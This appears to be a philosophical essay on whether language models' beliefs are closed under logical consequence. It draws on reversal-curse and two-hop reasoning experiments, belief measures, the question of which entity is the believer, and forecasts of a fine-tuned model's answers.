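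Suppose a model believes "a = b" to degree 0.9 and "b = a" to degree 0.1. The sentences are either both true or both false, and the score is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 either way. If the model believed each to degree 0.5, the score would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 either way. The unequal beliefs are less accurate whether the sentences are true or false, so a believer that aims at truth has a reason to make them equal.

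Hofweber and colleagues add that a violation may be hard to interpret, because text from the internet contradicts itself and a model with incoherent beliefs may just have learned that text well. This explanation doesn't apply to the invented celebrities. The training documents contained no claim that anyone other than Barrington had directed "A Journey Through Time", so the model had learned nothing that conflicted with the reversed fact.

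### What a wrong answer shows

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about her language, from performance, what she says on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows her grammar. A defender of closure can similarly say that models believe the conclusion but sometimes fail to express it. Berglund and colleagues allow for this possibility when they warn that models learn to predict what people write, so a model may have inferred a fact that it doesn't report.

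The defence is fairly convincing for joined questions, because the same models, with unchanged weights, often answer correctly once they can write an intermediate step. For reversed questions, the main support is that Llama 3 8B could usually pick out the director in multiple-choice questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is probably a problem of recalling facts backwards.

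Lin and colleagues argue that the name and the description appearing together in training can't fully explain why the models chose the right option, because names and descriptions also appeared together in the description-first facts, on which the models did little better than chance. But that near-chance performance makes it harder to attribute beliefs on the basis of answers, because the models could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly. They believed that he was the composer if reliable answers to one kind of question are enough for belief, but not if belief also requires using the fact in a simple choice.

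Hofweber and colleagues propose a measure of belief that doesn't require the model to recall a name. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and define its degree of belief in p as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the probability that the model assents, in whatever words, and ds(p) is the probability that it dissents. If it assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise evades the question, its degree of belief is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The measure assumes that the model's answers are sincere.

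The question "Is it the case that the director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington?" names both the film and the director. If a model answered yes to it and no when the question named someone else, that would be evidence that the model believes the reversed sentence but can't recall the name when given only the film. An internal state that met Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards would be better evidence, since it wouldn't depend on the model's answers.

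The failure would still matter even with such results. Someone who asks who directed the film doesn't know the name, so a belief that the model can express only when given the answer is of little use to her. A defender of closure can still claim that models believe the reversed fact, but only by weakening the connection between belief and answers that makes closure useful for prediction.

### Which believer?

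Whether a missed conclusion shows a missing belief also depends on what counts as the believer. The believer could be the weights, a single forward pass, or an instance, which is the model together with the text in its current conversation.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether the distinction between an instance's beliefs and those of the base model makes a practical difference. They let a model reason in writing for a while, then split the conversation into branches and measured the degree of belief in each. Beliefs changed meaningfully as the model reasoned, so they conclude that the distinction is sometimes useful.

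If the believer is a single forward pass, a wrong immediate answer is strong evidence that it lacks the belief, because the pass has no further chance to use the information it contains. But then the argument only shows that closure fails for a believer that lasts for one pass and can't reason in further steps.

If the believer is an instance, it changes as the model writes. The argument then applies to the instance before the name "John Lennon" appears in the text, and the instance after that may well believe the conclusion.

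The weights are the most natural choice if we ask what a model believes in general, but then it's unclear how much written reasoning to allow. Crediting the weights with everything the model could work out would be too generous, since a model that solves a hard mathematical problem after fifty pages of reasoning didn't already believe the solution. A limit of a sentence or two would include most two-hop conclusions and exclude difficult theorems, but it's hard to give a principled reason for that limit.

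The choice matters less for reversal, where writing usually gives the model no useful intermediate step.

### Present models and later ones

The claim that the failures persist as models grow is partly a report about existing models and partly a forecast. The report is true of the models in the published tests, though researchers have tested joined questions on much newer models than they have reversed questions.

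The forecast is weaker for questions that require combining facts, since the compositionality gap has narrowed in larger and newer models. Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear how the ability to combine facts without writing out the steps changes with model size. Their tests with invented facts also support a forecast only weakly, since the artificial way the models learned those facts may have caused some of the failures.

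The reversal curse probably occurs because models lack practice in the missing direction, a cause that doesn't depend on model size. This suggests that larger models will keep failing if developers train them in the same way on facts stated in one order. But developers can change the training too, so we can't conclude that the next models they build will fail.

Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, give a reason to take such changes seriously. They trained Google's older T5 models on carefully designed synthetic text, and argue that these models held logically consistent and probabilistically coherent degrees of belief. If they are right, suitable training text can produce some of the coherence that ordinary training leaves out, although consistency does not guarantee closure.

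The forecast also depends on how much closure requires. If a closed believer has to believe every consequence of its beliefs, we don't need an experiment to know that no finite system is closed, because it can't work out all of them. Balesni and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can't solve certain problems without a chain of thought, though they add that it is unclear how much these limits matter for models with over a hundred layers. If a closed believer only has to draw one-step conclusions, the two failures are evidence about today's models. But neither the proofs nor the experiments show that the failures will remain no matter how models are made more capable.

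### Forecasting one model's answers

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". An employee confirms that the model answers correctly when asked what Barrington directed. Because she assumes closure, she is 95% confident that it will answer "Daphne Barrington" when asked who directed the film.

The squared error of her forecast is 0.05² = 0.0025 if the model answers correctly and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it doesn't. Someone who gave every answer a 50% chance of being correct would always have an error of 0.25. The table applies her forecast to the results for invented celebrities whose names came first in the training sentences.

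| Where the fact is | Question | Model | Correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Open | GPT-3 175B | 0% | 0.90 |
| Weights only | Four names to choose from | Llama 3 8B | 78.3% | 0.20 |
| Prompt | Open | GPT-3 175B | 100% | 0.0025 |

The assumption of closure predicts the model's answers almost perfectly when the fact is in the prompt, but much worse than a coin toss when the model has to recall the name from its weights. When the model has four names to choose from, the assumption does slightly better than a coin toss. An employee who assumed that the model could only repeat facts in the order it had learned them would predict the first result correctly and the last one badly. It is better to make separate assumptions about facts in the prompt and facts in the weights.

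Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish between changing a model's beliefs through training and changing them through new information in a conversation. The second is much closer to the expansion K + p, at least for an inference as short as a reversal, but it lasts only as long as the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues also found, with their larger body of invented knowledge, that the change does not extend to every consequence.

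The company could therefore add a search system that looks up the film's title in its documents and puts the relevant sentence in the prompt. Lin and colleagues mention external databases as one source of such hints. The employee's forecast would then be good whenever the search found the right sentence. Fine-tuning the model on the same documents wouldn't justify the same confidence, even if the model passed every test in the original direction.

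A forecast based on closure is most accurate for joined questions when the model can reason in writing and reliably recalls both facts. It is least accurate when the model has to answer immediately and the second step depends on a newly taught fact.

Assuming closure also tends to predict a model's answers about famous people and events well, because, as Berglund and colleagues point out, large training sets are likely to state such facts in both orders. So an employee who tests the model on presidents and film stars will probably trust it too much when she asks about the company's own customers.
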